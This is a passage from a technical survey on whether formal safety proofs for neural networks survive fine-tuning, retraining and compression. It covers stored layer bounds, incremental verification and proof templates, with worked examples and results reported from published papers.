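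Hidden neurons also have no equivalent of a function's interface. Nobody specified that h1 should stay between 0 and 2. That range followed from the old weights, and the training step raised its upper end to 2.15 without any penalty.

When a change in an early layer widens one neuron's range, that wider range feeds into every neuron it connects to in the next layer, so later bounds can shift even where the later weights haven't changed. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same process for rounding errors, where each layer can introduce its own error and subsequent layers amplify it.

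A network can lose more through catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses earlier abilities as it trains on different data. If the old examples are no longer in the training set, performance on them can get worse without increasing the training loss. Properties verified for the old kind of input can then stop holding. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that even benign updates can cause this. It argues that without a guarantee that covers the update in advance, developers in safety-critical fields have to re-evaluate the whole model. That is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because the old training data is unavailable.

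### How far a weight change can move the output

A property still holds after an update if the worst output moves by less than the margin, so it helps to know how far a weight change can move the output. Suppose a network has no biases and uses an activation function, such as ReLU, that maps zero to zero and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never increases the distance between two values. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Layer k has the weight matrix Wₖ with norm aₖ, and the update adds a matrix Dₖ with norm dₖ to Wₖ.

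Call the values after layer k zₖ in the old network and z′ₖ in the new one, for the same input x. Before the activation function, the two versions of layer k differ by

(Wₖ + Dₖ)z′ₖ₋₁ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ = Wₖ(z′ₖ₋₁ − zₖ₋₁) + Dₖz′ₖ₋₁.

The term with Wₖ carries forward the difference from the previous layers, stretched by a factor of at most aₖ. The term with Dₖ is the error that layer k adds. Let Pₖ be the product of the old norms a₁ to aₖ, and let Qₖ be the product of the sums (a₁ + d₁) to (aₖ + dₖ). The new network's values after layer k − 1 have length at most Qₖ₋₁‖x‖. If the difference at that point is at most (Qₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁)‖x‖, then after layer k it is at most

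aₖ(Qₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁)‖x‖ + dₖQₖ₋₁‖x‖ = (Qₖ − Pₖ)‖x‖.

Both networks start from the same input, so the initial difference is zero. Applying the step to each of the L layers gives

change in output ≤ [(a₁ + d₁)(a₂ + d₂)…(a_L + d_L) − a₁a₂…a_L]·‖x‖.

If ten layers of norm 2 each change by 1%, the output could move by up to 2.02¹⁰ − 2¹⁰, or about 107, times the length of the input. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) derives bounds with a similar product structure for networks without activation functions, and describes their growth in deep networks as roughly exponential in the size of the change per layer. With a 1% change per layer, the bound on the change is 10.5% of the product of the old norms for ten layers and 170% for a hundred.

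Real changes are usually far smaller than the bound, which allows for the worst case, where each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For a large square matrix of random weights, the greatest stretch is about twice the typical one, and ReLU then sets roughly half the values to zero. After ten such layers of norm 2, a typical input would come out shorter than it went in, although the bound allows it to grow 1,024 times as long. Trained matrices aren't random, but their directions of greatest stretch rarely line up perfectly either. The errors from different layers can also partly cancel, and a specification covers only some inputs and some combinations of outputs.

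The bound applies when the small network's weights are scaled by 1.1, because the hidden biases are zero and the unchanged output bias cancels out. Both layers have norm √2, as does the input (1, 1), so the output at that input can change by at most (1.1² − 1)·2·√2 = 0.59. Property B still holds because the actual change, 0.42, is less than its margin of 0.5, but the bound is too loose to prove this.

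Using the old network's actual activations gives a more specific estimate. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much the gap between two class scores can shift at a given input. If one layer changes and none of its weights moves by more than ε, the bound is proportional to ε and to the sum of the activations entering that layer, with a further factor for each later layer, since later layers can amplify the error. If only the last layer changes, the shift is at most 2ε times the sum of the activations entering it.

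The same reasoning shows how much fine-tuning can change the small network's last layer without violating its properties. If each of the three output weights changes by at most ε, then y changes by at most ε(1 + h1 + h2). The hidden values h1 and h2 sum to at most 2, so y changes by at most 3ε. Property B therefore still holds after any such update with ε up to 1/6, and property A still holds with ε up to 1/2.

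How much quantization changes a network's outputs depends on the number of bits. *QEBVerif* (2022) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a network and reports generally much smaller output errors for the 8-bit version. As the input regions grew, the 4-bit version became less robust and its quantization error increased. The paper suggests the two effects are related, because with fewer bits a small input perturbation can cause a hidden neuron's value to jump sharply.

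### Retraining from scratch

After retraining from scratch, the distance between the old and new weights says little about how differently the networks behave. One reason is permutation symmetry. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons in a hidden layer, then

ReLU(PWx + Pb) = P·ReLU(Wx + b),

because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Applying the reverse reordering to the next layer's weights restores the original output. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so about 10³⁸⁷ orderings compute exactly the same function.

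Different sets of weights can compute the same function, but a stored certificate covers only one of them. Swapping the small network's two hidden neurons, which made the old split on h2 useless, also makes the certificate fail because the second neuron now ranges over [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves y unchanged but expands h1's range from [0, 2] to [0, 4].

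A tool could deal with these symmetries by matching the neurons and rescaling them, but two training runs usually learn different functions as well. Networks typically have many weight settings that fit the training data, and the random starting weights affect which one training finds. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifiers ten times each and measured how often two runs chose different classes for the same test image:

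| Dataset | Average accuracy | Disagreement on all test images | Disagreement on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% |

The accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points or less on each dataset. If a new training run assigns an image to another class, any local robustness property that requires the old class around that image is false, and running the network on the image is enough to show this without a verifier. Even if the class stays the same, the property may fail elsewhere in the region around the image.

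Retraining can produce a different network even when the starting weights and the order of the data stay the same. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept both fixed. The runs were identical on CPUs, but on GPUs small differences in the arithmetic made the weights diverge within 100 steps, and the final networks gave different predictions for 3.7% of images.

Changing the training data also makes networks disagree. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of networks on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine benchmarks, the two networks' accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

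These studies measured predictions at single inputs. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, instead checked formal properties of 780 policies trained to steer a small robot. They used three reinforcement-learning algorithms, with 52 random seeds for each, and saved five stages of training per seed. Every policy they kept had succeeded in at least 96% of its training episodes, but only two satisfied all six properties. These properties rule out certain collisions and endless turning on the spot.

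With PPO, the algorithm that produced the safest policies, 63 of the 260 policies provably avoided driving into an obstacle straight ahead. At that rate, retraining one of those 63 from a new seed would probably lose the property, even if the new policy performed just as well.

### How many properties survive further training

Fine-tuning starts from the verified weights, so its results should be better, but few researchers have measured how many formal properties survive it. Amir and colleagues provide one measurement, because they saved each policy at five stages. They looked for cases in which a property held at one stage and failed at a later one. They tested two properties, which ruled out endless left and right turns, for each of the 52 seeds, giving 104 chances per algorithm:

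| Algorithm | Cases in which a property held and was later lost | Queries on these properties with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 21 of 104 | 270 of 520 |
| Reinforce | 10 of 104 | 113 of 520 |
| PPO | 1 of 104 | 68 of 520 |

PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, which Amir and colleagues give as the likely reason for its stability. Some queries went unanswered, nearly all because they ran out of time, so the true number of losses could be higher, especially for DDQN. The denominator also includes seeds for which the property never held, so these figures understate the risk of losing an already verified property.

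How many properties survive retraining also depends on how similar the new data is to the old. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) found that ordinary retraining preserved 37 of 42 properties on ACAS Xu networks and 10 of 10 on an income classifier, where the new data resembled the old. It preserved none of 50 on image classifiers retrained on entirely new classes. Their verifier is incomplete, so some of the lost properties may have been true but unproved. But accuracy also collapsed on the image classifiers, which suggests that much of the loss there was real.

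A count of lost properties may not show how much safe behaviour remains. In an experiment in *SafeAdapt* (2026), agents learned to cross a small grid without falling into holes, then trained without restrictions on a grid with the holes in different places. Before the extra training, they chose a safe move in every state of the old grid where a wrong move was dangerous. Afterwards, they still did so in 88% of those states, but the guarantee for all states no longer held.

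The remaining 12% was enough that only 10% of runs across the old grid avoided the holes. In a second game, where the agents had to avoid poisoned apples, they chose safely in 93% of the dangerous states after retraining, and every run was still safe. The practical effect of a lost guarantee therefore depends on whether the system reaches the inputs where it now fails.

### Which guarantees have margin to spare

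Guarantees don't all break at once when the weights change. In the small network, scaling the six connection weights shows how long each kind of evidence lasts. The table gives the largest scaling factor, rounded down, at which each method still proves the property:

| Evidence | Property A (margin 1.5) | Property B (margin 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ranges for the hidden neurons | 1.00 | No proof |
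| Intervals, computed again | 1.08 | No proof |
| Linear bounds, computed again | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Split on h2, with each case bounded again | 1.32 | 1.11 |

The split leaves no unstable neurons, so the last row also shows where the properties themselves become false. Property A is true for much longer than its stored certificate is valid.

Stored ranges are the most fragile evidence because a verifier normally saves exactly the ranges it computed, with no slack. If an update raises the computed upper end of even one range, the check fails. A certificate for a network with hundreds of neurons is therefore likely to fail after almost any full fine-tuning run, however small the changes. Fine-tuning only the last layer is an exception because every stored range for the hidden neurons is still correct, so the checker only has to repeat the final step.

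A guarantee about a whole system can fail after retraining even if the network still satisfies its own verified property. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering robots, notes that an update can leave a safety monitor miscalibrated or make the network incompatible with the filter that corrects its actions. Developers then have to identify which assumptions the update affects and repeat the checks that depend on them.

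Some guarantees hold for every setting of the weights. If the small network ended with a step that replaced y by the larger of y and 0.5, property B would hold after any amount of training, though the outputs might not be useful. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves that a type of layer is monotone whenever its parameters meet a few basic conditions, such as being positive. If the layer's construction enforces those conditions, training cannot break the guarantee. This works only for properties that a designer can build into the architecture, and local robustness around a particular image usually depends on the trained weights.

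## Can stored layer bounds be rechecked against the updated network?

A verifier that saved its layer bounds can test them against the new weights without repeating the search that produced them. The test often fails after full fine-tuning, because saved bounds normally have no slack. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which the test succeeds and ways to repair a proof when part of it fails. Its intended application is automated driving, where developers keep encountering inputs they didn't plan for and fine-tune the network in response, often with a very small learning rate.

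### The condition on each layer

Suppose the network has n layers and the old proof stored a set for each one, S₁ to Sₙ. Each set might be a box of neuron ranges. The new network satisfies the specification if three conditions hold:

- The new first layer maps every input in the region into S₁.
- For each i from 1 to n − 2, the new layer i + 1 maps every point of Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁.
- The new last layer maps every point of Sₙ₋₁ into the safe set.

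The updated network then maps any input in the region into S₁, then into S₂, and so on to a safe output. The last condition uses the safe set instead of Sₙ, so outputs may leave their old range as long as they stay safe.

Each check starts from a stored set rather than the previous check's result, so a tool can run all n checks at the same time. With enough processors, the total time is that of the slowest check. Each check involves only one layer, so the widest layer limits how hard a check can be.

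A tool can also keep only some of the stored sets. With six layers, it might keep S₂ and S₄, which leaves three checks: layers 1 and 2 must map the input region into S₂, layers 3 and 4 must map S₂ into S₄, and layers 5 and 6 must map S₄ into the safe set. These checks are larger, but they are easier to pass because the values after layers 1, 3 and 5 no longer have to stay within stored sets. If the tool keeps none of the sets, it has to verify the new network from scratch.

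The stored sets must be enough to prove the property on their own, and the ranges from a successful verification aren't always enough. In the small network, linear bounds prove property B (y is at least 0.5) by tracing h1 and h2 back to the same inputs. The stored ranges, [0, 2] for h1 and [0, 1] for h2, don't record that connection, so they allow y = 0. The layer check therefore fails for property B even if no weight has changed.

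### Reusing a simplified network

Some verifiers prove a specification on a smaller network, called a network abstraction, whose possible outputs include every output of the original. Cheng and Yan observe that the old safety proof still holds if the abstraction also covers the updated network, so the tool only has to recheck that coverage.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides a proof in the same way. One part shows that the abstract network is safe, and the other shows that it covers the original. The abstraction removes neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer's bias to compensate. In the paper's example, two of the removed neurons always output 0 and a third ranges from 0.09 to 0.11. The third has an outgoing weight of −5, so the interval is [−0.55, −0.45].

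An update can easily break this coverage. If the weight of −5 became −5.2, the removed neuron could contribute −0.572, which is outside the interval. The abstraction also copies the weights of the neurons it keeps, and full fine-tuning would change those too. To cover the updated network, the abstraction would need some margin in both the interval and the copied weights. Elboher and colleagues described their method but reported no measurements of it, and Cheng and Yan's experiment tested only stored layer sets.

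### A 10% change in the small network

Take the earlier update that scales the small network's six connection weights by 1.1. The proof of property A (y is at least −0.5) has one stored set, the box of hidden ranges, so there are two checks:

- **First layer:** h1 can now reach 2.2 and h2 can reach 1.1, above their stored limits of 2 and 1. The check fails.
- **Last layer:** Starting from the stored ranges, y is at least 3 − 1.1·2 − 1.1·1 = −0.3. The check passes.

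One failure is enough to lose the proof, although property A still holds.

Cheng and Yan repair a single failed set by replacing it with a larger one and propagating that set through the new layers. If the result fits inside a later stored set, the repair is complete, because the checks from that point on have already passed. If it never does, the tool has to analyse the rest of the new network with conventional methods. In the worst case, the failure is in the first layer and the tool has to verify the whole network again.

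The small network is such a case. Only the output layer comes after the failed set, so the repair just recomputes the intervals. They again give only y ≥ −0.63, so the repair fails.

### Storing wider sets

A developer who expects updates can widen the stored sets in advance. If the hidden limits in the small network are raised by 8%, to 2.16 and 1.08, both checks pass as long as the connection weights grow by no more than 8%. At 8%, the last layer gives y ≥ 3 − 1.08·(2.16 + 1.08), which is just above −0.5. No box works at 10%, because a box large enough for the first check is too large for the last one.

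Widening a set therefore makes it easier for the previous layer's outputs to stay inside it, but the next layer has to give safe results on more points. Das and colleagues describe another drawback for proof templates, the widened sets that *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced for sharing a proof between queries. A neuron's wider range is more likely to include zero, which makes the neuron unstable, and each unstable neuron adds an approximation error that grows through the later layers.

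A set with a different shape can do better than a wider box. Suppose the tool replaces the separate upper limits with a limit on the sum, h1 + h2 ≤ 3, which the old ranges imply. After the 10% change, linear bounds show that h1 + h2 is at most 2.75, so the first check passes. The last layer gives y ≥ 3 − 1.1·3 = −0.3, so the second check also passes.

With a limit of 2.25 on the sum, even property B still holds after the change. Linear bounds are then too loose for the first check, but splitting on the sign of h2's input shows that the sum never exceeds 2.2. The last layer gives y ≥ 3 − 1.1·2.25 = 0.525.

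Choosing which relations to store is difficult. A layer with 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and the relation that matters may involve more than two neurons.

### Solving part of the network exactly

The other remedy is to keep the stored set and calculate more precisely whether the new values stay inside it. This can't help when the check covers one layer and both sets are boxes, because interval arithmetic already finds each neuron's true maximum over a box. It can help over two layers. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs:

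- n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)
- n2 = ReLU(−2·x1 + x2)
- n3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- n4 = ReLU(2·n1 + 2·n2 − n3)

With both inputs in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives n4 an upper bound of 12, which the old proof stores. If the inputs can go up to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives 12.4, which is above the stored bound, so the check fails. But the stored bound still holds, because an exact solver finds that n4 never exceeds 6.2. Interval arithmetic gives a higher number because it ignores that n1 and n2 can't both be large for the same input.

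Cheng and Yan use this example for a larger input region, but the same slack can also allow for a change in the weights. If the inputs stay in [−1, 1] and all the weights in both layers grow by 10%, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 14.52, which exceeds 12, but the true maximum is 7.26, still far below 12.

An exact solver usually treats such a check as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input t between l and u, the solver adds a 0-or-1 variable a and requires the output z to satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ t − l·(1 − a). These constraints force z = t when a is 1 and z = 0 when a is 0. In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of these variables, so the solving time can double with each unstable neuron.

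In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) applied exact encoding to a whole digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs. The method proved robustness for 40% of the images and took an average of 6,100 seconds per image. Attacks had already shown that the network was not robust on another 10%, so about half remained undecided.

Their own method encodes a few important ReLUs exactly and approximates the others with linear constraints. It bounds the neurons one at a time, and its worst-case complexity is exponential only in the number of ReLUs it encodes exactly. Combined with a short run of α,β-CROWN for the easy cases, it left 8% to 15% of cases undecided on the harder networks, with average times of 46 to about 420 seconds. These times are for complete verification. Rechecking two layers is a much smaller problem, but the tool may have to solve it twice for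 every neuron in the stored set, once for the lower bound and once for the upper bound.

### Enlarged input regions

Cheng and Yan also consider a network whose weights stay the same while its input region grows. This is much easier to handle than a weight update, which requires the tool to recheck every layer that changed. If the first two layers map the enlarged region into S₂, the old proof still covers the remaining layers, which haven't changed.

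They give a second condition for enlarged regions, based on a Lipschitz constant ℓ. Moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most ℓ times that distance. If every new input is within κ of the old region, the outputs can therefore leave their old range by at most ℓκ. In their example, ℓ is 100, κ is 0.02 and the old outputs lie in [1, 8], so the new outputs must lie in [−1, 10], which is inside the safe range of [−10, 10].

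This condition doesn't apply to changed weights because it compares one network's outputs at two inputs, while an update requires comparing two networks at the same input. The old constant may also be invalid for the new network.

### The scaled-vehicle experiment

Cheng and Yan tested their method on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that uses a camera to follow a race track. Its network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, then replaced its last layer and trained it on track images they had labelled by hand.

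Verification tools couldn't handle the full network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers that come after the convolutional layers have extracted features from the image. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each feature across their data, added a buffer, and used the resulting box as the input region. The proof covers every combination of feature values in that box, but a track image could still produce values outside it. A monitor on the vehicle recorded any such values while it drove, and Cheng and Yan used them to define the enlarged regions.

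To produce weight updates, they froze the convolutional layers and fine-tuned the network repeatedly, each time starting from the previous version. Freezing those layers kept the feature values the same, so every version could share one input region. They used ReluVal, a verifier based on intervals that carry linear expressions of the input, and split the verified part of the network in two. All the properties survived. The table gives the time for each recheck as a share of the original verification time:

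| What changed | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input region, same weights | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The best result, 0.16%, was for a larger input region on an unchanged network. The best result for weight updates was 4.19%. The 37.52% in the first case is high partly because the original verification was quick, which left less time to save.

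The times for fine-tuned weights include only the slower half of the recheck, assuming both halves run at once. On a single processor, the recheck could take up to twice as long, or about 8% to 75% of the original time. The experiment also covered only four small updates to part of one network, so it shows that layer checks can succeed after fine-tuning but not how often they do.

### Verifying a network while it adapts

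Some networks keep learning after deployment. For example, a robot's model of human movement may adapt to the person in front of it, and each update needs a new check before the robot relies on the model. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, tried to make these checks fast enough to run after every update. Their verifier splits the input region into branches and bounds the output on each one. It reuses work from earlier checks in three ways.

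After an update, the verifier keeps the old branches and bounds each one again. In one example, the input ranges over [−5, 3] and the output has to stay between −2 and 12. Bounding the whole region gives outputs up to 13, which is too loose. Splitting the input at −1 gives output bounds of [2, 10] for one half and [0, 5] for the other, which proves the property. Reusing this split is sound because the two halves cover the input region whatever the weights are. An old split may suit the new network badly, though, so the verifier builds new branches if too many of the old ones become undecided.

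**Preparing for changes.** Before an update, the verifier replaces each weight with an interval and computes bounds that hold for all weights inside those intervals. The bounds still apply after the update if every new weight is inside its interval, so the verifier only has to check that. For example, a weight with the interval [1.9, 2.1] can move from 2 to 2.1. In the small network, property A can still be proved with intervals of 8% either side of each connection weight, by the same arithmetic as for the widened box. The proof covers updates that move the six weights in different directions as well as uniform growth.

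Stored ranges before the first changed layer remain correct, so the verifier can load them and compute only the rest. Wei and Liu did this for an update that changed only the last layer. Full fine-tuning also changes the first layer, leaving no ranges to load.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts a person's movements from three earlier velocities. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the verifier used 250 branches. The weights changed at each of 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001, and the intervals allowed for five times the largest change seen in one step. In separate runs, the weights stayed fixed while the input region shifted, and the verifier used other methods, including a Lipschitz bound and input regions enlarged in advance.

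| What changed | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Speedup | Share of inputs verified, without and with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.55 s | 0.434 s | 27× | 93.7%, 93.1% |
| Last layer only | 11.40 s | 0.121 s | 94× | 94.4%, 93.7% |
| Input region only | 11.23 s | 0.954 s | 12× | 99.9%, 97.0% |

The paper's figure of "up to 100×" therefore comes from updates to the last layer. When all the weights changed, keeping the branches reduced the time to 3.9 seconds, and the weight intervals reduced it to 0.434 seconds.

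These speedups are for proofs that cover most of the input region but not all of it, as the last column shows. Wei and Liu sampled points from the region and counted those in branches that the verifier had settled. After weight updates, about 6% of the points were in undecided branches even without reuse.

The savings were smaller on an image classifier. For weight updates, the average time fell from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds. For images that gradually dimmed, it fell only from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds, because most of the methods for shifting inputs need branches the verifier has already proved safe, and many branches in this test contained violations.

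Weight intervals also helped less when the weights changed faster, because faster changes require wider intervals, which give looser bounds. In the movement network, the early layers tended to change most, and loose bounds there affect every later layer. These changes also make storing bounds for the early layers less useful, since that works best when those layers don't change at all.

### Later work on layer bounds

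Layer sets have since proved useful for verifying networks that are too large to analyse whole. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) divides a network into consecutive parts and verifies each separately, with a box of ranges at every boundary. Its central theorem is that the whole network satisfies the specification if each part maps its box into the next one. This has the same form as Cheng and Yan's condition.

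The first boxes are often too loose. When they are, the tool samples the values that occur at a boundary, picks a box between the sampled range and the proved one, and runs a verifier to check it. If the verifier can prove only a slightly larger box, the tool uses that one. Duong and colleagues tried this on 140 robustness properties of seven networks, using a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Their tool proved 95 of them, compared with 45 without tightening the boxes and 14 for the best conventional verifier. On a network with 110 convolutional layers, it proved 13 of 20 properties, while the conventional verifiers ran out of memory or time on all 20.

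Duong and colleagues verified one fixed version of each network, but their boundary boxes are what a recheck after an update would need. The boxes would probably have to be looser, because tightening a box makes the next part of the network easier to verify but leaves the part before it less room to change.

Most research on updated networks has pursued approaches other than rechecking stored layer bounds. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the history of splits from the old proof, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification mainly as this kind of reuse. *SafeAdapt* computes a certified weight region before training continues and keeps every update inside it.

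## Can one proof serve many queries and many compressed networks?

Finding a good widened set takes extra time, which a developer recovers only by reusing the set. There are often many chances to do so. Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, estimates that a network in a safety-critical system has about 10,000 to 100,000 specifications. Many of them can concern the same input. For example, an attacker might cover a 2-by-2-pixel patch of a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit. The patch has 729 possible positions, and each one is a separate query for the verifier.

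### Sharing a proof between queries

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer et al.) introduced proof templates for this situation. Two patches in opposite corners of an image have no pixels in common, but the ranges they produce tend to overlap more and more in later layers, so one box at a middle layer may cover the ranges from many patches. To build a template, the verifier takes the ranges at a middle layer k from one proof about the image and widens them as far as the property allows. If a later query's ranges at layer k fit inside the template, the verifier stops there. Otherwise, it continues to the output as usual.

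In the small network, property A requires y = 3 − h1 − h2 to be at least −0.5. The original ranges, [0, 2] for h1 and [0, 1] for h2, give y ≥ 0, so their upper limits can rise by a total of 0.5. One possible template is [0, 2.3] for h1 and [0, 1.2] for h2, which gives a minimum y of exactly −0.5.

Suppose a later query lets both inputs range over [0, 1.1]. The hidden values reach at most 2.2 and 1.1, so they fit inside the template and the verifier can skip the output layer. Another query might let x1 range over [0, 1.25] and x2 over [0, 0.5]. Then h2 can reach 1.25, which is outside the template. The verifier continues with the query's own ranges and finds y ≥ 3 − 1.75 − 1.25 = 0, so it still proves the property. When a query falls outside the template, the verifier takes a little longer but can still prove anything it could have proved without the template.

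Fischer and colleagues' method reduced the computation needed for verification by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9 on networks with fully connected layers. In networks with convolutional layers, it could place templates only after the last convolutional layer, when much of the computation was already done.

### Moving a template to a compressed network

Developers often compress a trained network to run on a phone or other small device, and they may compare several compressed versions before choosing one. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduces FANC, a tool that makes templates on the original network and reuses them on each version. The versions must have the same architecture, so that layer k has the same neurons in each.

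A template from the original network proves nothing about a compressed one until the verifier has checked two things with the new weights:

- **The later layers.** Starting from any point in the template, the new layers after k must still give a safe output. FANC checks this once per template and discards any template that fails.
- **The earlier layers.** The ranges that the new network produces at layer k must fit inside a template that passed. FANC checks this separately for each query.

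If both checks pass, the property holds for the compressed network. The argument is the same as for Cheng and Yan's layer sets, with one stored set instead of one per layer. FANC can be used without knowing how much the compressed network's outputs differ from the original's.

For property A, if the first-layer weights grow by 10% and the output weights stay the same, the template still implies y ≥ −0.5. The new hidden ranges, [0, 2.2] and [0, 1.1], fit inside the template, so the proof transfers. A template of [0, 2.5] and [0, 1] is equally valid on the original network but would fail here, because h2 can now reach 1.1.

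If the output weights also grow by 10%, rechecking the template gives 3 − 1.1·2.3 − 1.1·1.2 = −0.85. This is below −0.5, so the tool discards the template. The verifier then falls back on the query's own ranges. With intervals, these give −0.63, which still doesn't prove the property, though linear bounds would. FANC falls back on whichever verifier the developer has chosen, so FANC proves at least as many properties as that verifier does alone, but it isn't guaranteed to prove more.

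### How FANC makes and adjusts templates

FANC makes several templates per image in case some fail on a compressed network. It divides the image into square patches. For each patch, it looks for the largest amount by which the patch's pixels can vary while the verifier still proves the property. It then stores the resulting ranges at layer k as a box. In the experiments, this gave 1 to 16 templates per image. Ugare and colleagues found that varying the pixels slightly less than the maximum often gave templates that worked on more networks.

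These experiments used the DeepZ verifier, which is more precise than interval analysis because it tracks linear relations between neurons. FANC drops these relations and stores each template as a box, because checking whether one box contains another only requires comparing the ends of each range.

On a compressed network, the ranges for a query usually fit inside the template for most neurons but extend beyond it for a few. To try to prevent this, FANC runs the original image, without any variation, through the first k layers of the new network, then widens the template to include a small box around the result. This takes little time because FANC only has to run one image, without computing bounds. The method remains sound because FANC checks the later layers after widening the template. The adjustment raised the overall speedup from 1.26 times to 1.5 times.

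### Speedups on quantized and pruned networks

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four image classifiers with between 1,400 and 8,960 neurons, all trained to be robust because the verifier usually failed on ordinary networks even before compression. For quantization, they stored the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers or 8-bit integers, and considered attacks that changed a patch, three separate pixels, or the image's rotation or brightness. The median speedup over DeepZ was 1.55 times, and the highest was 4.1 times.

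For pruning, they removed the smallest weights in steps of 10% and checked each version against every 2-by-2 patch. The table shows two of the digit classifiers. The "difference" is the largest relative change in any layer's values, measured on a sample of inputs.

| Weights removed | Fully connected network: difference | Speedup | Convolutional network: difference | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
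| None | 0 | 2.80× | 0 | 1.50× |
| 30% | 0.027 | 2.75× | 0.009 | 1.53× |
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.78× | 0.086 | 1.49× |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.09× | 0.16 | 1.48× |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.97× | 0.27 | 1.36× |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.99× | 0.47 | 0.97× |

The templates kept nearly all their value up to a point and then lost it abruptly. A developer can measure the difference almost instantly and use it to guess whether a transfer is worth trying. It is only a guide, though, because at a difference of 0.16 one network had lost most of its speedup and the other almost none.

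In the first row, the fully connected network's proofs ran 2.80 times as fast with no change to the weights, so the speedup comes from sharing each template among 729 queries. Transferring the templates saves the time needed to make new ones. After 10% pruning, ordinary verification took 31.1 seconds per image and FANC took 11.4. Making the original templates had taken 11.2 seconds. If FANC had needed the same time to make new ones, the total would have been 22.6 seconds, a speedup of about 1.4 instead of 2.7.

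These speedups exclude the time spent making the templates. When Ugare and colleagues included that time and counted the verification of both the original network and one quantized version, the speedup ranged from 0.99 to 2.35 times. For the series of ten networks in the pruning experiment, it ranged from 1.36 to 1.73 times.

The weakest quantization results came from a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with 8-bit weights. Only 28% of its adjusted templates passed the recheck of the later layers, compared with 54% for the two 16-bit formats. Verifying the 8-bit version took the same time as with DeepZ alone for attacks on three randomly chosen pixels, and was 1.14 times as fast for attacks on three pixels near the centre of the image.

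FANC also gives no overall speedup on the most studied specification, in which every pixel can vary by up to ε. That specification needs just one query per image, so the time spent creating a template can't be spread over several queries. All the modified networks in these tests came from compression after training. Fine-tuning can move weights further and in less predictable directions, and the experiments don't show how many templates would remain valid after it.

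### When templates save time

Das and colleagues studied how much templates can save and when they only add work. They start with a formula for the speedup S on a single network. Suppose a network has L layers that each take equally long to analyse, and the verifier uses m templates at layer k for r queries. Let ρ be the share of queries that fit inside a template. Let a be the cost of making one template and b the cost of comparing a query with one template, both as multiples of the time for one ordinary query. Then

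S = 1 / [1 + a·m/r + b·m − ρ·(L − k)/L].

The two middle terms are overheads, and the last term is the saving, because each query that fits the template skips the L − k layers after it.

Consider a seven-layer network with one template at layer 2 and 729 queries. Suppose making the template takes as long as ten queries and each comparison takes 2% as long as a query. If 80% of the queries fit the template, it saves 0.8·5/7 = 0.57 of the original time and adds 0.034 in overhead, so verification runs about 2.2 times as fast. If none fit, verification is about 3% slower. The template saves time overall once more than about 5% of queries fit. With the template at layer 6, the verifier can skip only one layer, so the speedup is 1.09 even if 80% of queries fit. With a single query, the template would make verification take more than ten times as long.

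Layer choice therefore involves a compromise. Early templates skip more work, but fewer queries fit inside them.

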